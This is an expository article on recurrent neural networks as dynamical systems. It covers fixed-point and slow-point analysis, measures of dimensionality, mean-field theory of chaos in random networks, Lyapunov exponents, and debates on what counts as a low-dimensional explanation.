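# Chaotic and High-Dimensional Recurrent Networks, and the Limits of Low-Dimensional Explanation

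## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and how fixed points explain them

A recurrent neural network consists of simple units whose outputs feed back, directly or through other units, into their own later inputs. This feedback gives the network an internal state that carries over from one moment to the next, which suits it to tasks that unfold in time, such as holding an item in memory or producing a rhythm. Neuroscientists use these networks as models of brain circuits, and engineers use them to process sequences. In both uses, a training algorithm usually sets the connection weights to bring the output close to a target. The algorithm doesn't specify how the network should produce that output, so a person can train a network that works without understanding why it does.

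One common way to study how a trained recurrent network computes is to treat it as a dynamical system, a rule that assigns a direction and speed of change to every possible state. Researchers hope that a few special states, and the motion near them, will explain the whole computation. This has largely worked for many small networks trained on simple tasks. In networks whose activity is chaotic or spreads over a great many dimensions, the method fails or explains only part of the computation.

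Much of this work uses the rate network, a model in continuous time with N units:

dx/dt = −x + Jφ(x) + Bu

Here x is a list of N numbers, the activations of the units. The function φ, usually the hyperbolic tangent, converts each activation into a "firing rate" between −1 and 1. The matrix J holds the weights of the connections between units, and B holds the weights on the external input u. The term −x makes an activation decay to zero when the unit receives no input. The network's output is a weighted sum of the firing rates. Before training, each entry of J is typically drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance g²/N, where g is the coupling strength.

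The state space has one axis per unit, so the activity at one moment is a point and the activity over time is a curve, called the trajectory. F(x) denotes the right-hand side of the equation under a constant input, and a fixed point is a state where F(x) = 0. An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in. It may be a stable fixed point or a limit cycle, which is a closed loop that the state goes around forever. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, inside the state space. Neuroscientists call a curve of fixed or nearly fixed points a "line attractor". A network could store a continuous quantity, such as a running total, as a position along this curve.

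The dynamics near a fixed point depend on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F. For the rate network, its entry in row i and column j is −δᵢⱼ + Jᵢⱼφ′(xⱼ), where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying a very small displacement from the fixed point by this matrix gives the displacement's rate of change. A displacement along an eigenvector with a real eigenvalue keeps its direction and grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and produce rotation, with the real part giving the growth rate and the imaginary part the angular frequency. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and it is a saddle if some real parts are negative and others positive. A saddle with a single unstable direction can collect states from a large region of the space and send them in one of two directions, which is roughly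 what a decision requires.

### Searching for fixed and slow points

Stable fixed points are easy to find, since one can run the network until it stops. Running the equation backwards finds the points that repel in every direction. Neither trick finds saddles. The standard remedy dates from 2013, when Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into a minimisation problem. They defined

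q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

half the squared speed of the state, which is zero at fixed points of every kind and positive everywhere else. At a fixed point the matrix of second derivatives of q is the Jacobian's transpose times the Jacobian, and such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues. A saddle of the dynamics is therefore (barring zero eigenvalues) the bottom of a bowl in q, and an ordinary minimiser rolls into it.

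Because q can have many minima, the minimiser has to start from many places. Sussillo and Barak ran the trained network on its task and picked starting states at random from the trajectories, using 600 for a 1,000-unit network that stores three bits. This keeps the search in the region that the computation visits, but doesn't guarantee that it finds every minimum. One then computes the Jacobian and its eigenvectors at each point found, and tries to work out how the regions connect and whether real trajectories follow the connections.

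Their two-dimensional example is small enough to do by hand:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The first line is zero when x₂ = 0 or x₁ = ±1, and the second when x₂ = x₁/2. Both are zero only at (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2). The Jacobian has rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (1/2, −1). At the origin its eigenvalues are (−1 ± √3)/2, about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle. At each of the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, so these are attractors. From (0.2, 0), the dynamics move away from the origin to the attractor at (1, 1/2), so simulating forward would not find the saddle, however long it ran. Gradient descent on q from the same state ends at the origin. The system can therefore be read as a choice between two outcomes, with the stable direction of the saddle marking the local boundary between them.

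Sussillo and Barak also argued for analysing slow points, where the state moves slowly without stopping. Expanding F around any point gives a constant term, a linear term and higher-order terms, and a linear description is useful where the linear term outweighs the rest. At a fixed point the constant term is zero, so this is always true in some neighbourhood. At a slow point it may still be true in a ring-shaped zone, far enough out for the linear term to exceed the small constant and near enough for it to exceed the quadratic term. Their example is the system dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a), dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂, which has two fixed points when a is negative. These merge at a = 0. For slightly positive a there are no fixed points, but q still has a local minimum at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2), the "ghost" of the lost pair. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 0 and −2 (the article prints −√2, but its own matrix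 gives −2), so states move quickly on to a line and then drift along it.

A 100-unit network trained to output the average of the last two input pulses used slow points to hold the two values. These points formed a two-dimensional sheet with only two true fixed points, rather than the plane of fixed points a designer would build. The state drifts along the sheet in runs of 1,000 seconds, but a trial lasts only about 30, so the drift hardly matters. To test whether the slow points explain the network's behavior, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a patchwork of linear systems, one for each slow point, and compared how the two responded to a pulse. The patchwork reproduced the storing of the new pulse (mean squared error 0.0067) much better than the shifting of the previous one into the older slot (0.074).

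The threshold for counting a point as slow or fixed varies between studies. Sussillo and Barak accepted q up to 10⁻⁴ for that sheet. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) requires q below 10⁻¹⁰ for a fixed point, and *JEDI* (2026) uses a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a trained network and 10⁻⁹ for motor-cortex recordings. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) object that such thresholds are subjective and that a linear approximation around one fixed point cannot cover a region that contains several fixed points or a limit cycle.

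Linearizing around a fixed point only partly explains how a network produces sine waves. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to oscillate at any of 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input. For each frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop traced by the network's activity, with two unstable directions. The imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency. But oscillations in a linear system with an unstable spiral grow without limit, so the linear approximation cannot explain why the wave's amplitude stays constant. Marraffa and colleagues analysed a 100-unit network trained on a similar task by fitting a polynomial model on a two-dimensional manifold that starts tangent to the unstable directions and curves away from them. The model contains an attracting limit cycle, which explains the constant amplitude, and its frequency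 is 1.92 Hz, compared with 1.91 Hz in the full network.

The same group revised two well-known interpretations. In a 100-unit network that judges one of two sensory cues according to context, they found that the "line attractor" is a one-dimensional curve that, during the cue, has two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. The cue moves the unstable point, and the network's choice depends on which side of that point its state started. In a 256-unit network that remembers angles, the "ring attractor" is a loop of two slow trajectories that run from an unstable fixed point to a stable one. Every remembered angle drifts toward the stable point, so the memory eventually fades. Marraffa and colleagues argue that a true continuum of fixed points is unlikely because a small change in the weights would destroy it.

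Researchers still use the basic procedure, and on larger networks. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) applies it to a Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier with 4,096 recurrent neurons that takes 50 internal steps over fixed image features. The update also depends on a memory of past activity, so Hannagan froze the memory at a given step and searched for a fixed point of the remaining dynamics. The search converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, always to an attracting point. Because the memory changes at every step, the fixed point moves and the state lags behind it. On average, the state was 5.9 from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. This describes the motion accurately but is only a partial explanation. An untrained machine also has attracting fixed points, and Hannagan calls the lag largely structural, so the learned part of the computation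 must lie mostly in where the fixed point goes. The eigenvalues of his Jacobians all implied decay, yet the most sensitive direction typically grew about threefold in a single step before it shrank, so eigenvalues alone can miss short-term growth.

### What "dimension" means

"Low-dimensional" can refer to quite different quantities when it describes a network. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, use a ring in state space to distinguish some of them. The state space has one dimension per unit. A single angle specifies any position on the ring, so the ring's intrinsic dimension is one. A flat ring spans two linear dimensions and a warped ring spans three or more, but a single angle is enough in either case.

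A common measure of the linear dimension is the participation ratio. Take the covariance matrix of the activity. Its eigenvalues λᵢ are the variances along the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. Then

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio (PR) equals D. For eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 8 and the sum of squares is 22, so PR = 8²/22, or about 2.9. The same matrix has rank 4. Counting the components needed for 80% of the variance gives 3, and counting those needed for 90% gives 4. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the PR as a "softer" version of the rank and a lower bound on it. The PR also depends on which variable is measured. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025)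 finds that the inputs and outputs of the units have different participation dimensions unless the network is linear.

The attractor dimension is the number of dimensions that a network's long-run activity fills locally, regardless of how that activity bends. A limit cycle, for example, has an attractor dimension of one even if it winds through fifty linear dimensions. For chaotic networks, researchers estimate the attractor dimension with the Kaplan–Yorke formula. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) computes it alongside the participation ratio, which is a separate measure of dimension.

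If the connectivity matrix J has rank R, the term Jφ(x) always lies in the same R-dimensional subspace, and without external input any activity outside that subspace decays. Low rank therefore confines long-run activity to a few linear dimensions. But low-dimensional activity does not require low rank. A random network with weak enough weights has full rank, and its activity settles to zero.

Finally, the analyst chooses how many variables the explanation has. For the sine-wave network of Marraffa and colleagues, a 100-dimensional state space is consistent with a one-dimensional attractor and a fitted model with two variables.

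### What the explanation promises, and how it can fail

A low-dimensional explanation is meant to use a few variables, and a rule for how they change, to reproduce what a network does and predict how it responds to new inputs and disturbances. It is also meant to apply to more than one network. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, reports that networks trained on the same task can differ widely in their weights and still share the same arrangement of fixed points. Marraffa and colleagues go further and call the potential for reducing larger networks "virtually unlimited". Their evidence comes from three networks of at most 256 units, on tasks that need only one or two variables, and their method requires a known fixed point to start from.

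A network may have too many fixed points for a list of them to explain much. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Scardecchia (2025) studied random asymmetric networks of binary units and found that, when the units' self-coupling is weak, isolated fixed points coexist with exponentially many narrow clusters of fixed points.

A network may also have only a few fixed points, and these may not explain its computation because the relevant trajectories stay away from them. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 rate networks to add up one of two input streams, and all 40 developed the familiar lines of slow points. They then trained more networks with a penalty on activity that linearly predicted a standard network's activity. These networks solved the task with oscillations. They had unstable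 fixed points but did not keep the running total at or near them. The shared arrangement of fixed points is therefore partly a product of ordinary training, and it is weak evidence that a brain, which learns differently, has the same arrangement.

Activity that spreads over many dimensions is a further difficulty, because a plot in two or three dimensions leaves most of it out. Such a plot can miss the computation even when most of the activity lies in only a few dimensions. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2023) showed this with two networks trained to produce the same rotations. Four principal components captured 90% of the variance in one network, and five did in the other. The top two components reconstructed the output almost perfectly in the first network (R² = 0.99) but hardly at all in the second (R² = 0.005),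 which needed eight components for a good reconstruction. In the second network, the top two components rotated in the same direction in both conditions, while the output rotated in opposite directions. This network had started with large output weights, which allow a small component of the activity to drive the output.

The hardest failure to notice is a simple model that fits well but has the wrong mechanism. Recordings usually cover only part of a circuit, and Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues argue in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that this alone can cause a network fitted to the data to have the wrong mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) gives an example from a simulated zebrafish, where the true wiring is known. The best unconstrained model largely missed the input from one group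 of neurons to another and relied instead on spurious recurrent activity within the receiving group. A model that started with a map of which connections exist between the two groups, but not their strengths, recovered the right interactions.

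## Chaos in random networks and the theory of their typical behaviour

The rate network resists explanation by fixed points even before anyone trains it. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers showed this in *Chaos in Random Neural Networks* (1988), where they studied the equation without external input:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼφ(xⱼ)

Here φ is the hyperbolic tangent, and time is measured in multiples of a unit's time constant, which is how long an isolated unit's activation takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. The random weights stay fixed while the network runs. Their variance is g²/N, where the factor 1/N keeps the total input to a unit the same size however large the network is. Because Jᵢⱼ and Jⱼᵢ are independent, a unit can excite another that inhibits it in return.

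Activity in large networks of this kind decays to zero when g is below 1 and becomes chaotic when g is above 1. Chaos is bounded deterministic activity in which almost all nearby states separate exponentially fast. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes the change at g = 1 as a phase transition that becomes sharp as N tends to infinity. The standard explanation of the chaos describes the ensemble, meaning all the networks that the same random rule could produce, and derives what nearly every large member of it does, without listing fixed points or following the path of a particular network.

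### Why the silent state becomes unstable

The silent state, in which every activation is zero, is always a fixed point because tanh(0) = 0. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so the Jacobian there is J − I, where I is the identity matrix. Stability therefore depends on the eigenvalues of J. According to the circular law of random matrix theory, the eigenvalues of such a matrix spread evenly over a disk of radius g around zero in the complex plane as N grows. Subtracting I shifts the disk one unit to the left, so its rightmost point is at g − 1. Below g = 1, every perturbation of the silent state dies out. At g = 1.5, the fastest-growing perturbation has a growth rate of 0.5 per time constant, so it grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in two time constants.

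At that coupling strength, about 11% of the disk's area lies to the right of zero, so a network of 1,000 units has roughly 110 unstable directions at the silent state. The unstable points in Sussillo and Barak's two-variable example and their sine-wave network had one and two unstable directions, respectively. Takasu, Gast and Kennedy (2026), in *Local connectivity balance shapes population dynamics in random recurrent networks*, point out that in any large network with a disk-shaped spectrum, the number of unstable directions is proportional to N once the disk's edge crosses the threshold.

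Because of this instability, the network leaves the silent state, and the saturation of tanh keeps its activity bounded, but it could still settle at another fixed point or on a cycle instead of becoming chaotic. Chaos can also occur without the instability. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) considers nonlinearities of a different shape and finds chaotic solutions at values of g below 1, where the silent state is still stable. Determining whether a network is chaotic therefore requires a theory of the activity itself.

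### One unit in place of N

Dynamic mean-field theory replaces the N coupled equations with a single equation for a typical unit. Helias and Dahmen (2019) trace the method to the physics of spin glasses, magnets with random interactions, in *Statistical field theory for neural networks*. They add that the 1988 paper left out much of the derivation and that many later studies started from its result. The argument below follows the version known as the cavity method, which Clark (2026) reviews in *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks*.

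Consider the total input to one unit, number 0:

η₀(t) = Σⱼ J₀ⱼφ(xⱼ(t))

The input to unit 0, Σⱼ J₀ⱼφ(xⱼ), is a sum of N terms, each of size around 1/√N. The central limit theorem would make this sum Gaussian if the rates φ(xⱼ) were independent of the weights J₀ⱼ, but they are not, because unit 0 also sends output to the other units. The cavity method removes this dependence by taking out unit 0 and letting the rest of the network run alone. The activity of the remaining units then cannot depend on the weights J₀ⱼ, so the input they would send to unit 0 is Gaussian.

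When the unit is put back, its output disturbs each unit j in proportion to Jⱼ₀, and the disturbance returns through J₀ⱼ. The returning signal is a sum of N products J₀ⱼJⱼ₀, each about 1/N in size and random in sign, so the total is only about 1/√N. Longer loops return a signal just as weak, so all of this feedback is negligible in a large network. If the weights were symmetric, every product would be positive and the sum would be about g², which is too large to neglect.

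The Gaussian input has mean zero, so its autocorrelation determines its statistics completely. Multiply the input at time t by the input at time t + τ and average. The cross terms cancel because different weights are independent, and what remains is g² times the average over units of φ(xⱼ(t))φ(xⱼ(t+τ)). In a large network this population average equals the autocorrelation of a typical unit's output. The whole network therefore reduces to

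dx/dt = −x + η(t), with ⟨η(t)η(t+τ)⟩ = g²⟨φ(x(t))φ(x(t+τ))⟩

where the angle brackets denote averages. The second equation is a requirement of self-consistency. The noise drives the unit, and the autocorrelation of the unit's output, multiplied by g², must reproduce the autocorrelation of the noise. The individual weights have disappeared, and only g and the shape of φ remain. The "noise" is not random in the network itself, where each input is a deterministic sum, but it has the statistics of noise.

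A second way to derive the same equations is to average the probability of whole trajectories over the weights and then take N to infinity. *Functional methods for disordered neural networks* (Schücker, Goedeke and colleagues, 2016) is a tutorial on this method, and *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba, 2026) applies it to networks whose units also receive external noise.

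### The autocorrelation as a rolling particle

Let Δ(τ) = ⟨x(t)x(t+τ)⟩ be the autocorrelation of the activation, with Δ₀ its value at lag zero, which is the variance. Write the single-unit equation at two times, multiply the two versions together and average. The derivatives with respect to the two times become +d/dτ and −d/dτ, which leaves

Δ″ = Δ − g²⟨φ(x(t))φ(x(t+τ))⟩

The activation x is linearly filtered Gaussian noise, so it is also Gaussian, and the average on the right depends only on Δ(τ) and Δ₀. For a given Δ₀, the equation has the form of Newton's law for a particle in one dimension, with Δ as position and τ as time. The force comes from the potential V(Δ) = −Δ²/2 + g²⟨Φ(x)Φ(x′)⟩, where Φ is the integral of φ, and x and x′ are Gaussian variables with variance Δ₀ and covariance Δ.

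The particle starts from rest at Δ₀, because the autocorrelation is smooth and symmetric around zero lag. It cannot go beyond Δ₀, because an autocorrelation has its maximum at zero lag. For g below 1, these two conditions rule out any activity. The initial acceleration is Δ₀ − g²⟨φ(x)²⟩, which is positive unless Δ₀ is zero, because |tanh x| is never larger than |x|. A positive acceleration would carry the particle beyond Δ₀, so Δ₀ must be zero.

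*Ergodicity Breaking and High-Dimensional Chaos in Random Recurrent Networks* (Martorell, Calvo and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the several motions possible above g = 1. The particle can rest at the bottom of a valley, where its position never changes and the network sits at a fixed point. It can oscillate, which corresponds to periodic activity. It can also start at exactly the height of the hilltop at Δ = 0, roll through the valley and climb toward the top without ever reaching it. The autocorrelation then decays to zero, so the network gradually loses all correlation with its past state. The starting condition, V(Δ₀) = V(0), determines the variance.

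Close to the transition one can solve the equation by hand. Keeping the first few terms of the expansion of tanh gives, to leading order,

Δ(τ) ≈ (g − 1) sech((g − 1)τ/√3)

At g = 1.1 the variance is about 0.1 and the correlations last about √3/0.1, or 17, time constants, so activity just above the transition is weak and very slow. The correlation time would become infinite at g = 1, but Mato and colleagues find that any internal noise with a finite correlation time limits it to a maximum that scales as one over the square root of the noise strength.

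### Two copies and the largest Lyapunov exponent

The potential alone doesn't determine which of the three motions the network follows, or whether the decaying one is chaotic. To determine this, one compares two copies of the network with the same weights but slightly different starting states. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the long-run average exponential rate at which the small difference between their states grows, and a positive value means chaos.

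Both copies send their activity through the same weights, so their effective noises are correlated. As long as the copies coincide, the correlation between the first copy at time t and the second at time s is Δ(t − s). Let δ(t, s) be a small departure from this value. Expanding the mean-field equations for the pair to first order gives

(1 + ∂ₜ)(1 + ∂ₛ)δ = g²G(t − s)δ

where G(τ) is the autocorrelation of the slope φ′(x). Now try a solution of the form e^{λ(t+s)}ψ(τ), with τ = t − s. At equal times it grows as e^{2λt}, which is right for a squared distance, and substituting it leaves

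−ψ″ + [1 − g²G(τ)]ψ = Eψ, with E = 1 − (1 + λ)²

This equation has the same form as the Schrödinger equation for a particle on a line, with the lag in place of position. The lowest energy E₀ gives the fastest growth rate, λ = −1 + √(1 − E₀), so the activity is chaotic if E₀ is negative.

We can find the sign of λ without solving the equation. Differentiating the equation for Δ with respect to τ shows that Δ′ satisfies the Schrödinger equation with E = 0. Since Δ′ changes sign at τ = 0 and the lowest-energy solution never changes sign, there must be a solution with lower energy, so λ is positive.

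Martorell and colleagues use a stability calculation of this kind to show that the oscillating solutions are always unstable, and that a fixed point is stable only if it is the sole bounded solution. Above g = 1 other bounded solutions exist, so the fixed point is unstable. Perturbations of either unstable solution grow and carry the network away from it. In the decaying case the two copies also separate, but each keeps the same statistics.

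Just above the transition, the largest Lyapunov exponent λ is (g − 1)²/2 to leading order. At g = 1.1, a small separation between trajectories takes about 200 time constants to grow e-fold, whereas the fastest-growing perturbation of the silent state takes 10. Linearising around the silent state would therefore overestimate the instability of the actual activity by a factor of 20. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, 2026) extends the calculation from the largest exponent to all of them.

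Mato and colleagues use the same two-copy idea to estimate λ in simulations. They run both copies with the same weights and external noise, reset the separation between them to a small fixed distance after every step, and average the logarithm of its growth. With time-varying noise, they find a range of coupling strengths in which the network is locally unstable but the two copies converge. Local instability and chaos are therefore distinct properties, and they begin at the same coupling strength only in special cases, such as a network whose random input is constant in time.

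### How far one network resembles the average

A theory of the ensemble is of little use for a particular network unless the network resembles the average. It does for some quantities, which physicists call self-averaging. Clark's work on linear equivalence distinguishes these from quantities that are not self-averaging. The autocorrelation of each unit in a single large network differs from the mean-field value by order 1/√N. Simulating one network with many thousands of units is therefore enough to test the theory, and repeating the simulation with new weights gives almost the same autocorrelation curve.

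The covariance between two particular units is not self-averaging. It is of order 1/√N, but its ensemble average is zero, so its sign and size depend entirely on the network and the pair. At N = 10,000, a typical covariance is around a hundredth of the variance, but there are N² covariances, and together they affect the participation ratio as much as the N variances do.

Small networks can behave differently from what the theory predicts. *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* (2025) reports that 740 of 3,000 simulated networks without any symmetry in their weights settled at a fixed point, while the others did not within the time allowed. *Dynamically selected steady states and criticality in non-reciprocal networks* (2023) simulated networks of 100 units and found that fixed points and periodic oscillations can appear in finite networks, especially near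 the transition, although only chaotic solutions remain stable in the same phase in the limit of infinite N. When g is close to the transition, a network of 100 units is therefore less likely to show the typical behaviour that the theory describes.

A single run of a random network can miss some of the activity that the theory describes, even if the network is infinite. Martorell and colleagues gave the weights a small positive mean, J₀/N, and found two kinds of behaviour in addition to silence and ordinary chaos. In one, every unit settles at its own constant value. In the other, "synchronous chaos", the units fluctuate irregularly around a non-zero population mean. The autocorrelation in synchronous chaos levels off at a positive value, so the activity always remains correlated with its past. The network also loses ergodicity, the property that a time average along one run equals an average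 over all possible runs. Every solution with a positive mean has a counterpart with a negative mean, and a single recording shows only one of them.

The fixed points of the mean-field equations correctly predict where the two transitions out of the silent state occur in this model, but not where the boundaries of synchronous chaos lie. Martorell and colleagues had to solve for the full autocorrelation to find those boundaries.

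### Does a theory of the typical network explain?

The theory explains why these networks are chaotic, where the chaos begins and how quickly the activity decorrelates, but not why a particular network gave a particular answer on a particular occasion. Philosophers of science disagree about how serious this kind of omission is.

Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism responsible, and its equations to causal relations among them. A model without these correspondences may fit the behaviour perfectly but still only describe it. They apply this to the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model, which captures how a person's two wagging fingers switch abruptly into step as they speed up but doesn't represent the nerves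 and muscles that cause the switch.

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, start from cases where the details seem not to matter. A crude model of particles hopping on a grid reproduces the flow of real fluids, though it resembles none of them. They argue that we explain the shared flow by showing that the differences between the fluids are irrelevant to it. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, makes a similar case for neurons. Cells with different ion channels can begin to fire in the same way, and mathematicians can reduce models of all of them to one canonical model. She holds that this model explains the common behaviour without the mapping that Kaplan and Craver require.

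The 1988 network is a good test because it can be described by two different equations. The equation for N units satisfies the mapping requirement trivially if the thing to be explained is an artificial network, since every weight in the equation is a weight in the network. The mean-field equation satisfies it in part. Its x stands for the activation of any unit, and its noise term η stands for a total input that one could record. But nothing in the equation corresponds to an individual connection, and the network contains no source of noise corresponding to η. The theory does make the predictions about interventions that mechanists ask for. For example, raising g from 0.9 to 1.1 should turn silence into slow fluctuations with a variance near 0.1. A strict mechanist would still call the theory incomplete, though a more lenient one could accept it as an explanation in terms of coupling strength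 and saturation.

The mapping requirement does not explain why one may ignore the individual weights. The derivation explains this and shows which networks the result covers, and a list of all the weights in one chaotic network would do neither. On this point, Batterman and Rice have the stronger argument. The input is Gaussian because it sums many weak independent contributions, and a unit's influence on itself vanishes because the returning signals cancel. For the result to hold, the weights need not follow a normal distribution, provided that their higher moments shrink fast enough with N. The result does not cover networks with heavy-tailed weights, where a few connections dominate.

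Still, Takasu and colleagues show that a detail that is irrelevant in one network can matter in a similar one. They subtracted from every weight a fraction of the average weight arriving at the same unit, so that excitation and inhibition nearly cancelled. This changes each weight by an amount of order 1/N, while a typical weight is of order 1/√N, and in a large network it alters neither the distribution of the weights nor their eigenvalues. The change has no effect on the dynamics when φ is tanh. When φ is a sigmoid that takes only positive values, it can drive a network from a fixed point into chaos. With rectified linear units, which output zero for negative input and leave positive input unchanged, it raises the coupling strength at which activity explodes from about 1.4 to about 1.8.

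This is because positive rates have a non-zero average, which gives each unit a constant input proportional to the sum of its incoming weights. The balancing removes this input. For tanh the average rate is zero, so there is nothing to remove. Treating the tanh network as the minimal model of all random networks would therefore omit a detail that matters in most of the others. Takasu and colleagues explain the effect by including the extra term in mean-field theory, so the result doesn't refute this kind of explanation. But theorists have to prove that a detail is irrelevant for each class of network, rather than infer it from a resemblance to the 1988 model.

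### Results about a single unit and a single network

Two lines of recent work weaken the assumption that a theory of the ensemble cannot describe individuals. The first concerns single units. Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon (2026), in *Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks*, ask whether the effective noise η continually adds new information. The answer depends on its power spectrum. By a classical theorem on Gaussian processes, if the power at high frequencies falls off exponentially or faster, the exact past of the process determines its entire future.

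When φ is the error function, the spectrum does fall off this fast, so in the limit of large N a complete record of one unit's past determines its future, even though λ is positive and the observer knows neither the weights nor the state of any other unit. This is compatible with a positive λ because λ measures how quickly two slightly different network states separate, whereas the prediction starts from the exact history of one trajectory. The rule for extending that history comes from the ensemble theory.

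The history has to be known exactly, which is hard to achieve in practice. Yadav and colleagues break the history into increasingly fine temporal modes and find that the prediction horizon grows only as the logarithm of the number of modes the observer can resolve. The result also fails for tanh, whose spectrum falls off slightly too slowly, so new information keeps arriving. The error function and tanh look almost alike on a graph, and networks using either one become chaotic as the coupling grows. The difference between the two functions is therefore irrelevant to why the networks are chaotic, but it determines whether one unit's past fixes its future. Whether a detail is irrelevant in Batterman and Rice's sense therefore has to depend on the question being asked.

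The second line of work brings a network's particular weights back into the theory. In *Covariance Spectrum in Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Shen and Hu proposed a formula for a single network's whole covariance matrix, given its weights. Wakhloo then derived the formula for the 1988 model in *Solution of a chaotic neural network at fixed connectivity* (2026), using diagrammatic expansions, and Clark derived it for a wider class of units, using the cavity method. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026) develops equations for the correlations between given pairs of units in spiking networks.

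The idea is to split each unit's activity into a linear response to its input and a remainder. Clark shows that the remainders of different units are almost uncorrelated, even though the activities themselves are not. The remainders can then stand in for independent noise that drives a linear network with the same weights. At frequency ω, the covariance matrix of the rates is

K(ω) = r(ω)M(ω)M(ω)†, with M(ω) = [I − S(ω)J]⁻¹

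Here r(ω) is the power spectrum of the remainder, and † denotes the conjugate transpose. For the 1988 model, S(ω) = β/(1 + iω), where β is the average slope of φ. Mean-field theory provides r and β, and J is the actual network's matrix. For typical random weights, each off-diagonal entry is of order 1/√N, and its error is of order 1/N. In simulations at g = 2.5, the formula followed the covariances of individual pairs of units, and did so more closely as N increased.

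The formula partly answers the objection about single networks. A network's output is a weighted sum of its rates, so the output's variance depends on the covariances between particular units, which the original theory could not provide. With the formula, we can calculate these covariances from the wiring and trace them to it. We still cannot calculate the output at a given moment, because that depends on the starting state as well as the weights.

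The equivalent linear network is stable because gβ is less than 1, which is also the condition for Δ = 0 to be a local maximum of the potential in the particle picture. Its activity would decay to zero without external noise, whereas the real network is chaotic and generates its own fluctuations. As Clark stresses in the paper on Lyapunov exponents, the two networks share a covariance matrix but differ in other respects. A researcher who fitted a noise-driven linear model to the covariances of a chaotic network could therefore match nearly every entry and still wrongly conclude that external noise drives the activity.

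The formula also assumes that the weights are a typical random draw, and training makes them atypical. Training selects weights for the behaviour they produce, which is what an account of the network's answer would have to explain. Mean-field theory can handle some added structure if it is simple. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017), for example, solves networks whose weights are the sum of a random matrix and a low-rank one. If training changes the weights in a less orderly way, the cancellations that the derivation relies on might not occur.

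## How many fixed points a chaotic network has, and where they lie

Mean-field theory explains the activity of the 1988 network without a list of its fixed points, but such a list might show how the activity is organised. One could try to compile it using Sussillo and Barak's method of minimising the squared speed. What the list would explain depends on how many fixed points the network has and whether its activity comes near them.

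The silent state at g = 1.5, with its 110 or so unstable directions in a network of 1,000 units, shows how different these fixed points are from those in small trained networks. The number comes from the slice of J's eigenvalue disk that lies to the right of 1, whose share of the area is

[arccos(1/g) − (1/g)√(1 − 1/g²)] / π

At g = 1.5 this is (0.841 − 0.497)/π, or about 11%. At a saddle with one unstable direction, one can predict which way the state will leave from the sign of a single number. With 110 unstable directions, the state can leave along any combination of them. Recording only the sign of the displacement along each direction would still leave 2¹¹⁰, or about 10³³, possibilities.

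### Counting without finding

The Kac–Rice formula gives the average number of fixed points over the ensemble without locating any of them. Take a function F of one variable that crosses zero in several places. Near a crossing with slope F′, the values of x that keep F within a narrow band of height h form an interval of length h/|F′|. Adding up these lengths and dividing by h would count a crossing with slope 2 as half a crossing. Multiplying by |F′| corrects this, so that every crossing counts once. With N variables, the determinant of the Jacobian takes the place of the slope, because its absolute value is the factor by which F stretches a small volume. The average number of fixed points is therefore

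E[number] = ∫ E[ |det(−I + JD(x))| δ(−x + Jφ(x)) ] dx

Here E is the average over the random weights, and D(x) is the diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′(xᵢ). The delta function δ, the limit of the narrow band, restricts the count to states with zero velocity.

The determinant is hard to average because the slopes differ between units. Wainrib and Touboul (2012), in *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, avoided this difficulty by working just above g = 1. They showed that all fixed points there lie in a small ball around the silent state, and they used the silent state's Jacobian for the whole ball. The logarithm of its determinant is a sum over the eigenvalues of J, which the circular law turns into an integral over the disk. They concluded that the average number of fixed points grows as e^{cN}, with

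c = ln g + ½(1/g² − 1)

Close to the transition, c is approximately (g − 1)². Below g = 1, the silent state is the only fixed point.

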